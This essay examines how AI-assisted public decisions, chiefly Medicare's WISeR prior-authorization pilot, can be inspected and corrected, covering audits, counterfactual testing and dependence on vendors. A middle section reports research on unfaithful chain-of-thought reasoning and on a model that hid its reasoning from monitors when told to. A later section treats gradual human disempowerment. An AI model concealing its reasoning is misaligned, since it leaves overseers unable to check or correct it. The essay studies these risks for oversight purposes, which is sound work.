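Doctors gave many of the early warnings. A pain clinic submits many requests, so it can notice changes that Ana can't see from her own letter. Clinics also knew how quickly they had treated patients the year before. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved.

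CMS was already writing to the companies by then, and Hanson describes the letters in the *Newsweek* article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*. On 6 February CMS told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. On 20 February it threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer, in Ohio, whose online portal had missed an extended deadline. A week later it wrote to Zyter, in Arizona, after learning that the company had sent no decision letters.

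CMS went further in its letter of 17 March to Virtix Health, in Washington, citing doctors' complaints about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether Virtix was following its guidance. Over the summer CMS ordered the company to produce a corrective plan, but the reason was that Virtix had missed the 72-hour limit on decisions, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). An agency can identify late decisions from timestamps, but someone has to reread the files to find out whether denials were wrong.

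### Reporters and the records lawsuit

About ten weeks after the launch, Fu's *New Medicare program using AI leaves WA patients in pain* gave one of the first detailed accounts of a patient's case. Keith Magnuson, 83, could barely walk 100 yards because of a narrowed spinal canal. In late February the programme refused one part of the procedure his doctor had recommended, and he said this blocked the whole treatment. That June, CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* described similar problems in other states, including the case of an Oklahoma farmer who spent ten hours on the road to get one injection.

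These reports showed that patients were waiting, but reporters couldn't see how the companies made decisions. EFF had asked CMS for contracts, audits and any tests of the AI for accuracy, bias or invented information. It sued after about eight weeks and published the first records more than seven months after its request. The records showed that one request for approval had gone unanswered for 83 days and that two companies had refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months. Virtix had refused more than it approved. A 2025 planning document included a possible extension of the programme to cancer treatment and air ambulances.

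CMS's warning letters to the companies became public only in October, at least seven months after CMS sent them. EFF's list of records includes CMS's audit procedures and quality measures, but no results from tests of the AI. EFF said in September that important questions about the AI systems remained, and CMS was still producing documents.

The lawsuit can't end the programme because it is only a request for records, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out. Doctors and others have challenged WISeR itself on several legal grounds, but no court had suspended it by late June, according to National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026).

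### Congress

The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. The Department of Health and Human Services, of which CMS is part, told GAO that the notice creating WISeR was only guidance and did not change what Medicare covers. GAO disagreed, reasoning that doctors in the six states had to follow new procedures and that the outcomes of claims might change when companies with new technology and a financial interest in savings decided them. GAO did not find that outcomes had changed, and it called the ultimate effects on coverage decisions unclear.

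GAO can't stop a programme, but its finding let opponents use a faster procedure to seek a repeal vote, as Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* explains. The Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking up the repeal. Even if both chambers had passed it, the president could have vetoed it.

The other attempt was through the budget. On 9 June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee adopted, by voice vote, an amendment that would bar federal money for WISeR or anything similar in traditional Medicare. The spending bill containing it then stalled, and Congress passed temporary funding that left the programme running. In mid-November Holland & Knight (2026) expected another short extension into early 2027, with the health spending bill among the last to appear, if it appeared at all. Democrats take control of both chambers on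 3 January, but the six-state Medicare pilot is unlikely to have decided the elections.

### The case for the programme

Medicare had a serious problem with at least one of the 13 treatments, skin substitutes. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites KFF's finding that they accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on these services in 2024. Average spending per service had risen from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200. The department's inspector general warned of possible fraud after total spending on skin substitutes rose nearly 700% in two years. Refusing unnecessary procedures saves money and can also protect patients from injury.

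CMS had some evidence that advance approval works. Its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an evaluation of an earlier programme for non-emergency ambulance trips, which found no increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths. But regional contractors review those ambulance requests, and their pay doesn't depend on refusals. The case for reviewing skin substitutes also doesn't justify reviewing epidurals, which many of the patients' and doctors' complaints mention. KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* notes that CMS has also changed how it pays for skin substitutes, which may reduce spending on them without WISeR.

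The programme has reduced treatment. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared changes in the six states with those elsewhere, using data up to June 2026. Epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). The researchers can't yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. Some patients may also have gone without treatment because their doctors never asked for approval, and auditors who examine only refused requests would miss those patients.

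### Faults of the AI and faults of everything else

Most of the documented failures have ordinary causes, and a programme staffed entirely by people could have failed in the same ways after six months' preparation. Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before launch that it hadn't fully tested its software, and said it would automatically approve every request until the system was ready. That could have produced wrongful approvals. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed timetable and said its technical problems had not affected the clinical reviews.

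The refusals are harder to explain. Officials estimated that the company in Texas approved only 62% of requests first time, compared with more than 90% in Medicare Advantage. But CMS chose these treatments because it suspected overuse, and doctors were new to the paperwork. At Virtix, the high refusal rate could come from the AI, the clinicians, the payment method, missing documents, or requests that didn't meet the rules. To separate these causes, CMS could ask independent doctors to decide a random sample of requests without seeing the company's answer, then compare their decisions with the AI's recommendation and the clinician's final decision.

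### Which steps of correction are complete

The programme has got much further in correcting delays than in finding out whether its criterion has moved away from medical need:

| Step | Late decisions and missing letters | A possible shift away from medical need |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | Done by February 2026 | Doctors and CMS have raised suspicions |
| Someone proves the pattern | Done, from CMS's and contractors' records | Not done |
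| A body with authority takes it up | Done, by CMS | CMS has questioned one company; Congress has debated the payment method |
| It orders a change | Done for some companies | Not done |
| The change is carried out and harm repaired | Partly; some companies reported fixes | Not done |

Even the delays will be hard to repair. CMS can make a company answer within 72 hours from now on, but it can't undo the months patients spent in pain, and patients who gave up may not appear in any list of appeals.

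The first credible outside report of harm came about two months after WISeR began. In the earlier comparison, the first credible outside warning took 20 months for Robodebt and ten years or more for the Dutch and Horizon cases. CMS announced WISeR openly, doctors had a direct interest in complaining, and patients knew what treatment they had been refused. Medical associations had also warned of the risk of wrongful denials before the launch. By December 2026, nine months after CMS questioned the denial patterns at Virtix, the public record still did not show whether those denials were wrong.

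## Whether AI criteria are harder to inspect than human ones

Outsiders still can't say whether the AI, the clinicians or the payment method explains the high refusal rates in Medicare's WISeR programme. The "black box" inside the software is only one of at least three sources of opacity, and the law deals with some of them much better than others.

*Secrecy* is the easiest obstacle to remove. A vendor may claim its model as a trade secret, or its contract may stop an agency from releasing details. Both restrictions exist only because the law enforces them, so a legislature can make exceptions. For instance, it could forbid agencies from buying any system that courts and auditors can't examine.

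*Lack of expertise* among overseers is harder to fix. A judge could have the complete home-care model and not know how to evaluate it. This problem is older than AI. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who said during a technical Supreme Court case about air pollution, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." A legislature can pay for technical staff, but it can't guarantee that judges will understand what the staff tell them.

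Finally, there are *models that nobody can yet read*, including their developers. A large language model's answers depend on billions of numbers set during training, and no one can work out from those numbers what rule the model follows. A statute can't change this, but it could keep such models out of certain decisions, for example by making the home-care agency use a short formula, though the formula would perhaps be less accurate.

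### The case that algorithms are easier to question

Nobody can directly inspect a caseworker's criteria either. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, argue that this makes discrimination by people very hard to prove. An employer may lie about why he rejected someone, or he may not know, because people often choose automatically and construct their reasons afterwards. They cite eye-tracking research that found hiring managers spend an average of six seconds on a résumé.

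"Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" (Kleinberg et al., 2018) accepts that the only way to find out what an algorithm will do is to run it, but argues that investigators can do without reading it. The paper distinguishes the *screener*, which scores each applicant, from the *trainer*, which builds the screener from past data. People choose what outcome the trainer should predict, what information it may use and which past cases it learns from. Those choices determine the screener more or less mechanically, so investigators can look for the fault there.

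Suppose a police force wants a model to rank recruits. A model trained to predict arrests will favor different recruits from one trained to predict good relations with residents. A human recruiter can say he wants "good officers" without defining the term, but engineers have to specify which outcome the model should predict. Investigators can then ask whether that choice fits what the force has rewarded in its promotions. They can also retrain the model from the same data. If their version is much more accurate, someone may have tampered with the original or built it carelessly.

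Investigators can also run a *counterfactual test*, changing one fact in each file and rerunning the model, as reporters did with Rotterdam's fraud scores. Suppose a home-care agency uses a model to decide who qualifies. It approves 45% of city applicants but only 37% of rural ones. An investigator takes the files of 2,000 rural applicants, gives each a city address and leaves everything else alone:

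| | Approved with city address | Refused with city address |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as filed | 700 | 40 |
| Refused as filed | 80 | 1,180 |

Approvals rise from 740 to 780, or from 37% to 39%. Only the 120 files whose result changed carry information about the address. If it made no difference on average, they should split about evenly. With $n_+$ files gaining approval and $n_-$ losing it, the usual test statistic is

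$$z = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{\sqrt{n_+ + n_-}} = \frac{80-40}{\sqrt{120}} \approx 3.7,$$

and chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 2,000 tries. So the address matters, but it accounts for only about two of the eight percentage points between city and rural applicants.

The investigator might then suspect past spending on care, the bad proxy described at the start. She runs the files again, this time also replacing each rural applicant's past costs with those of an equally frail city resident. If approvals rise to 44%, the address and the cost record together explain about seven of the eight points, and she knows what to ask the agency to change.

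Kleinberg and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they say experiments like this are impossible with people, given the experiments on judges described earlier. But those experiments compared different judges, so they couldn't show how one judge would have treated one defendant if a single fact had been different.

The test has an acknowledged weakness. A model that isn't given an applicant's race can still use her neighbourhood, which may reveal almost as much. An investigator who changes only the facts named in the law could then find no effect and wrongly clear the model.

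### Whether existing law can absorb automation

Cary Coglianese, an American law professor, thinks administrative law can already handle automated decisions because it has never demanded complete transparency. An agency that fines a company for storing food too warm must be able to rely on its thermometer, but it needn't explain how thermometers work. Similarly, Coglianese would have an agency that uses AI describe the type of algorithm, disclose its objective, and show that the results meet that objective at least as well as the existing process does. He also expects automation to keep agencies closer to their instructions, because thousands of officials can each stray from a policy, and an algorithm needs an objective precise enough to express in mathematics.

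The thermometer comparison is convincing when a system predicts something that people can later check, such as whether a patient returns to hospital. But no measurement can settle how much weight to give need relative to savings. Coglianese's view also relies partly on judges deferring to agencies on technical questions. In 2024, the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' interpretations of law. That ruling didn't concern technical evidence, but it may be a sign that judges are becoming less willing to defer to agencies.

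Caputo is more concerned with what overseers can understand. He describes a "capability-accountability trap", in which agencies need expertise to handle complicated problems, but that expertise makes their decisions harder for anyone else to follow. Legal requirements to keep records and give reasons were meant to help, but they have accumulated. In one recent case, changing a single number in an air-pollution standard took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation.

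A legislator's assistant can't absorb all that in an afternoon. Caputo argues that AI could translate it into ordinary language, pick out the assumptions the conclusion depends on, and answer questions about the rest. Earlier technologies also produced better records, but scarce human experts still had to read them. He thinks current systems could do the basic work if people tested and monitored them for each field. But he says it is speculative whether AI could ever verify that an agency's reasoning was right.

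Caputo's proposal would relieve the shortage of expertise, but an AI reader can't find what an agency has left out. In the humanities grants case, the government's first 27 documents contained no ChatGPT prompt, so an AI searching them would not have found one. The AI could also misstate what is in the documents. An assistant can guard against that by checking the passages the AI relies on, which is still much quicker than reading everything.

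### What the optimistic argument needs

Kleinberg and colleagues say their claim holds only if the law requires agencies and companies to store every component of an algorithm, including the training data, and to let others examine and experiment with it. Without such rules, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

Many systems don't meet these conditions. Vendors often refuse access, and they update or retire models. Repeating DOGE's question about the humanities grants today would test a newer version of ChatGPT than the one that answered in April 2025. Some systems also keep adjusting to new data, so a test in March may reveal little about a decision in June.

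Kleinberg and colleagues were writing about models that predict one outcome from a list of facts. A language model can respond to anything in a file, including its tone. It may also change its answer when someone rewords the prompt, so an investigator has to use the agency's exact prompt.

Language models can explain themselves in plain English, which seems to make their criteria easier to inspect. Many now write working notes, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If these notes showed what determined the answer, overseers could simply read them.

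### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

To test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer, researchers usually add a hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer, the reasoning should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 publicly available models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. How the developer had trained the model affected this rate more than the model's size did. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

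The exact percentages are uncertain, because Young found that three ways of judging the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Using a rough keyword count, he also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the working notes but only 28.6% of the final answers. If an agency sends applicants only the final answer, its letters will often omit a factor that the notes mention.

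Planted hints are artificial, and a model's written reasoning might reflect ordinary influences more accurately. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies without using hints, such as a model arguing for the same answer to two questions when that answer couldn't be right for both. Models trained to reason at length did better, but their written reasoning still didn't always match how they had reached the answer.

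Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, studied decisions closer to those of a benefits agency. They had seven models decide on job applicants, loans and university admissions, then changed one feature of each application at a time. They added a sentence about the applicant's religion to 2,500 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 90 extra approvals. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications that differed only in religion, the model treated the applicant's debts as decisive when it refused one loan and as outweighed by good credit when it approved the other.

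Most of the effects in hiring were only three to five points, and a third of the effects across all three tasks have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. In the paper, "bias" means any systematic influence, fair or not, and some of these influences, such as Spanish fluency, might be relevant to a job.

These results count against relying on stated reasons but support counterfactual testing, which is how the researchers found that the models' stated reasons were unreliable. Their method also makes audits less limited to what auditors think to measure. A separate AI system read 30 sample applications and suggested features that might matter, and the researchers then tested those features on the full set. This revealed influences that earlier researchers hadn't checked by hand, including how formally an applicant wrote.

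People's explanations are unreliable too, so a false explanation doesn't by itself make a model worse than a human decision-maker. A developer may also be able to correct a model's bias directly, which an employer can't do with a recruiter. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that models inferred race and gender from details such as an applicant's college, and that the resulting bias didn't show in their written reasoning. Instructions not to discriminate failed when the applications were realistic, but editing the models' internal representations cut the bias to below 2.5% in every case.

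### Reasoning that is becoming harder to monitor

Incomplete working notes can still be useful if they contain more evidence than the answer alone. But newer models won't necessarily write better notes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra performed a task, and a second model tried to work out what had influenced it from its notes, its actions or both. Astra wrote shorter notes than Sol and left them empty more often. When its notes were as long as Sol's, most but not all of the difference in their test results disappeared. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its notes looked independent of that opinion. A home-care model with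 the same tendency might be swayed by a daughter's letter but mention only her mother's mobility in its notes.

But Astra's final answers to those health questions cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. Monitoring of actions and answers alone improved overall, but monitors that could also read the notes still did substantially better. Astra was better at hiding its reasoning when testers told it to. OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from such tests, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that don't depend on reading a model's notes.

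Future model designs may make such methods more necessary. Fortune (2026) says safety experts were alarmed by Astra's reported use of a "looped" architecture, which passes internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more work without writing anything down. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the idea until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

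### Where the balance lies

Kleinberg and colleagues are right that a fixed scoring model is easier to inspect than a human decision-maker, provided that the agency keeps every version and lets outsiders run it. Rotterdam's model was too complicated for anyone to grasp at once, but reporters could measure how changing a single fact affected the score, which they couldn't have done with the city's caseworkers. If the vendor refuses access, the caseworker is easier to inspect, because a court can at least question a caseworker under oath.

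The comparison with human decision-makers is less clear-cut for a language model that follows a written policy. The policy is easy to read, but the model may not be deciding by it. Counterfactual tests still work, although they need more care because the model may give different answers to the same file. Suppose its answer changes on 6% of reruns when nothing in the file has changed. Then 2,000 pairs will produce about 120 changed results even if the address has no effect, but those changes will split roughly 60 to 60. A split of 80 to 40 towards city addresses would therefore still let an investigator show that the model favours them. To show that a particular applicant lost her place because of her address, the investigator would have to run her file many times with each address.

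An overseer can't list everything that influences an AI model, as she could with a formula. But an agency that uses a fixed version of the model, saves its prompts and allows repeated testing probably gives overseers more to inspect than caseworkers do. An agency that uses whatever version the vendor currently offers, and saves only the model's explanations, gives them less.

But an AI system's criteria are harder to inspect than a person's when the system is an *agent*, which plans and carries out many steps by itself. Suppose a city asks an agent to reduce waiting times for home care, and it reorders the queue, writes to doctors for records, and shifts staff between districts. If it takes 20 steps and would repeat each choice 95% of the time, it would repeat the whole sequence only about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). An investigator who changes one fact and sees a different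 outcome therefore can't conclude much from a single pair of runs. She can't repeat the real events, so she would need many runs in a realistic simulation that includes simulated doctors and staff.

Santoro argues that in such systems judgement is spread across the design, the objectives and continual adjustments, so no single official can fully explain how a system settled a conflict between goals. He would have governments decide, before buying a system, what it may optimise, which data it may use, when it must refer a decision to a person, and what triggers a review or an automatic pause. Vendors could win the contract only by showing that their systems observed these limits.

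Large human organisations are also hard to inspect. Officials settle many things in conversation, whereas an agent can log every message it sends. A complete log would show that the agent moved staff out of a district in May. To find out why it chose that district, an investigator would still need the agent's working notes or a simulation, which somebody would have to build.

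## Whether scale and dependence would defeat correction

Even if an overseer can inspect the criterion a system uses, scale could leave her too little time to do so, and an agency's dependence on the system could make the changes she orders too expensive to carry out.

### When decisions outnumber reviewers

Automation reduces the work each decision takes, so agencies tend to make more decisions. Before Robodebt, Australian officials looked into about 20,000 income discrepancies a year. By late 2016, Centrelink was sending about 20,000 automated letters a week.

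Suppose a benefits agency makes 10,000 decisions a year and has five auditors, who each re-decide 200 random cases from scratch. The agency then automates and makes a million decisions a year, but still has five auditors. About 5% of its decisions are wrong both before and after automation.

| | 10,000 decisions a year | 1,000,000 decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |
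| Margin of error for the overall error rate | ±1.3 points | ±1.4 points |
| Chance of seeing any example of a fault that affects 1 decision in 1,000 | 65% | 63% |
| Chance of seeing any example of a fault that affects 10 people | 65% | 1% |

The share reviewed falls a hundredfold, but the auditors can estimate the overall error rate almost as precisely as before, because precision depends mainly on how many cases they review. If retraining doubled the error rate everywhere, they would notice. They would also be about as likely as before to see an example of a fault that affects one decision in 1,000, though it would now harm 1,000 people a year instead of ten.

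Auditors who sample decisions from a large programme lose the ability to find local faults. If the model misreads the address format of one village and wrongly refuses ten people there, the auditors will almost certainly see none of those cases. A programme with a million decisions may contain many faults of this size. The auditors can review extra cases from small groups, but they have to guess which groups need it or wait for complaints.

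Scale is a bigger problem for appeals than for audits, because everyone who appeals has a right to an answer. Suppose an agency refuses 10% of applications and 10% of the people it refuses appeal. If applications rise from 10,000 a year to 1 million, appeals rise from 100 to 10,000. A tribunal that can hear 500 a year would end the first year with 9,500 unheard, enough to fill another 19 years. It could instead decide a few test cases and apply the results to everyone in the same position, but only if the law makes the agency follow those decisions, which the law did not do with the Robodebt rulings.

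In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can control the "capability-control gap". They add that a widening gap doesn't prove control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may have had spare capacity. The five auditors have enough capacity to detect a general shift, while the tribunal is overwhelmed.

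### When many organisations share a model

Scale also means many organisations may use the same model and make the same mistakes. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that this can do harm even when the model is better than the people it replaces. In their simplest case, two employers take turns hiring from the same candidates. If both use the algorithm's ranking, the second employer takes the best candidate left on the same list, so a mistake in the ranking can affect both. An employer who judges candidates independently will make different mistakes and may spot someone the algorithm underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under some conditions, each employer does better by adopting the algorithm, yet the two would hire better people overall if neither used it.

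The applicants have a different problem. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject the same qualified person about once in 100,000. If they all use one model and give it the same information, this will happen to one qualified person in ten. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure the effect by comparing how often every system fails the same person with how often this would happen by chance:

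$$H = \frac{P(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail a person})}{\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(\text{system } i \text{ fails a person})}.$$

In the example, $H$ is $0.1/0.00001 = 10{,}000$. Bommasani and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. The results were mixed for systems adapted from the same general-purpose model, and depended on how developers had adapted it.

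Someone who needs home care can usually apply to only one agency, whether or not agencies share a model. In home care, a shared model therefore mainly makes faults harder for overseers to notice. If one state refuses 15% of applicants and its neighbours refuse 10%, an auditor has a reason to ask why. But if all the states use one vendor's model and it drifts everywhere at once, no state stands out for the auditor to question. Medicare Advantage already has some of this concentration, since naviHealth processed half of the nursing-facility requests that the inspector general examined.

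A shared fault is easier to prove and fix once somebody has found it. The subpostmasters could pool evidence from hundreds of branches because those branches all used Horizon. A vendor can correct a shared model for every agency at once, whereas an agency that wants 200 caseworkers to change a habit has to persuade each of them.

But bad updates spread just as fast. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Agencies could reduce this risk by introducing each new model in a few counties first, which would also let auditors compare those counties with the rest.

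### When AI checks AI

If there are too few human reviewers, a language model could reread all million files, and AI agents already help to audit other models. But the checker may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

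Suppose an AI system wrongly refuses 1,000 people, and a second system checks its decisions. If the checker's faults are independent of the first system's and it misses 10% of wrongful refusals, it will catch 900. If it instead shares the first system's blind spot for 600 of the cases, such as those with untidy paperwork, and misses 10% of the rest, it will catch only 360. The agency may also become more confident in the other 640 refusals, because both systems produced the same result.

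The agency can detect this with a small number of human reviews. It has the AI checker read all $N$ refusals and asks people to decide a random $n$ of them without seeing the checker's answer. Let $f_i$ be 1 if the checker considers refusal $i$ wrongful and 0 otherwise, and let $h_i$ be the human verdict. The corrected estimate of the share of wrongful refusals is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - f_j).$$

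Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Suppose the checker processes 100,000 refusals and flags 4% as wrongful. People then re-decide 1,000 of them and find 70 wrongful, of which the checker had flagged 40. The checker missed 30 of the 1,000, or 3%, so adding that to its 4% gives a corrected estimate of 7%, with a margin of error of about ±1.1 percentage points. The human reviews alone would have given a margin of about ±1.6 points.

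An AI checker can make scarce reviewers more productive without anyone having to trust it, as long as the reviewers are independent and more reliable than the checker. But the estimate doesn't identify the 3,000 or so people whose wrongful refusals the checker missed. And if the agency cuts the 1,000 human reviews to save money, it will no longer be able to estimate how many the checker misses.

### When stopping costs too much

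Suppose the home-care agency gets 20,000 applications a year and used to have 40 caseworkers, who could each decide 500. After automating, it keeps four. If a judge then orders it to stop using the ranking, those four can decide only 2,000 applications a year. If hiring and training replacements takes a year, 18,000 applicants will have to wait, and many of them may need care as badly as Ana does.

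Judges can take such disruption into account. Since *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), US federal courts have weighed the seriousness of an agency's legal error against the disruption that cancelling its decision would cause, and they sometimes leave an unlawful rule in force while the agency repairs it. In England and Wales, a 2022 Act lets judges delay the effect of an order cancelling an unlawful decision. An agency that dismisses its caseworkers therefore also improves its chances of keeping an unlawful system, at least for a while.

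Public bodies have already found it hard to give up or change older systems, for several reasons:

- *Lost staff.* Michigan's unemployment agency cut about a third of its staff when it introduced MiDAS in 2013. It stopped the system from deciding fraud cases by itself in 2015, but kept using it. Officials then had to go back over about 22,000 automated decisions.
- *Lost skills.* In April 2020, when the pandemic caused a surge in unemployment claims, New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959. The state's benefit system still ran on it.
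- *Reliance on a supplier.* The Post Office gave up a plan to replace Horizon with a system from IBM, and later gave up building its own replacement. In 2025 it was still using Horizon, more than five years after the court judgment on its bugs.
- *Software that takes years to change.* In December 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled against a tax on savings and investments, because it taxed people on an assumed return even if they had earned less. The government has repeatedly postponed a tax on actual returns, most recently to 2028, partly because the tax administration needs time to rebuild its systems.

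None of these was a modern AI model, and ordinary bad management explains part of the trouble. An AI system might be easier to replace if a different model can follow the same written instructions. But replacing one model with another doesn't restore an agency's ability to work without one, and the new model may apply a different criterion.

Lost skills may go unnoticed for years. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that replacing staff with AI brings organisations visible savings but erodes the human skills that keep their systems manageable. Its clearest evidence comes from software development, where AI output still needs a lot of human checking. It also warns that with fewer junior jobs, fewer people will become experts. An agency with four experienced caseworkers and no trainees may look safe until they retire.

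Dependence on AI can also lead to more dependence. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), once AI sets the pace of work, people need more AI to keep up. For instance, if applicants use chatbots to write longer and more frequent appeals, the agency may need a language model to read them. Veitch argues that governments will find AI harder to withdraw as they build it into more of what they do. He mentions a Palantir executive who said in 2021 that the company's mission was to become "the US government's central operating system". That ambition doesn't show how much any agency depends on Palantir.

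Some public bodies have quickly stopped using an algorithm because they had another way to make the decisions. England's government could use the teachers' grades. Rotterdam and Amsterdam still had caseworkers who could choose whom to investigate. Medicare could end WISeR by going back to paying most of the claims it covers without advance approval. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly say that delegation alone isn't disempowerment, since people may still have the right to decide, a replacement for the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

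An agency can keep a fallback. The four remaining caseworkers could decide a random tenth of the home-care applications without seeing the ranking, which would keep their skills in use and give auditors a current human baseline. The agency's contract could require the vendor to keep old versions and hand over the data in a form that others can use. Once a year, the agency could practise working without the system for a week, as hospitals practise for power cuts. These measures cost money every year. Four people still couldn't do the work of 40, but they could train the others.

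The EU's AI Act will require that people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Once it stops, though, someone still has to decide any applications it was handling.

### Whether governments would still need people

A government that wants to be able to correct its AI systems can pay for caseworkers and better contracts. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, doubt that governments would keep wanting that ability. They describe *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps rather than a sudden AI takeover.

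The argument about states is that governments pay attention to citizens partly because of elections and courts, but also because they need people to work, pay taxes, and serve as soldiers and officials. People who are unhappy enough can strike, emigrate or refuse to cooperate. If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies and replace many officials and police with AI. It would then have less to lose by ignoring a court or running an unfair election.

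The losses in different areas could also reinforce each other. People who earn less have less money to support campaigns and newspapers. Companies that earn more can lobby for weaker rules. A government could use AI to influence citizens' beliefs, which would make it harder for them to organise. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to stop this. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, which they think could become permanent and might end in human extinction.

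The argument depends on four claims, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

**Governments listen to people partly because they need them.** Jonathan Weigel (2020) tested part of this in a large Congolese city, where the government sent tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods. Residents of those neighbourhoods were about five percentage points more likely to attend public meetings or submit evaluations of the government. So taxation made people demand more of a say, but the experiment didn't show that the government would ignore people it didn't tax.

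Kulveit and colleagues also point to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue. Michael Ross (2001) found that countries with large oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing resource income didn't generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners are another reason for doubt, since most do little paid work, yet politicians in rich democracies court them because they vote. But pensioners live among workers who expect to draw pensions themselves, which would not be true in a society where hardly anyone worked.

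**The claim that AI will do most of the work that people do now** is a forecast. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan report that US unemployment is below 5%, and that employment and wages are growing even in some jobs that looked vulnerable. Those figures describe the present, so they can't rule out large job losses later.

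**When one check weakens, others weaken too.** This happened without advanced AI in both Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, although another check eventually worked in each case.

Nobody can have direct evidence in advance that people will be unable to reverse the handover of decisions to AI. Public bodies have struggled to replace some systems, which shows that reversal can be slow and expensive, but not that it is impossible.

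### The case that institutions will have time to adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the forecast on which the argument depends. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting organisations to change how they work, and they expect the last to be slow. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan says in slides of the same title that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". He and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay mostly in control, and a growing share of jobs to consist of controlling AI. If they are right, an agency that automates would be training new overseers while it loses caseworkers.

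Slow adoption would give institutions time to find mistakes while they can still reverse them. But public bodies don't always move slowly, as WISeR and DOGE's grant cancellations show, and a government can bypass the officials who would have slowed it down. Replacing caseworkers throughout a government would take much longer. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is therefore a stronger answer to concerns about permanent dependence than to concerns about a sudden bad decision.

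They also recommend *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They first proposed it mainly for disasters and misuse, such as cyberattacks, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they say they should have made clear that it matters for diffuse risks too. For delegated decisions, resilience would include spare tribunal capacity, random audits and staff who can work without the system, none of which requires the government to predict which fault will occur.

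Building this capacity takes an effective government, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the United States doesn't reliably have one. They think decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions have weakened the government. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which their opponents also support. So their forecast that institutions will adapt may be too optimistic, even if their recommendation is sound.

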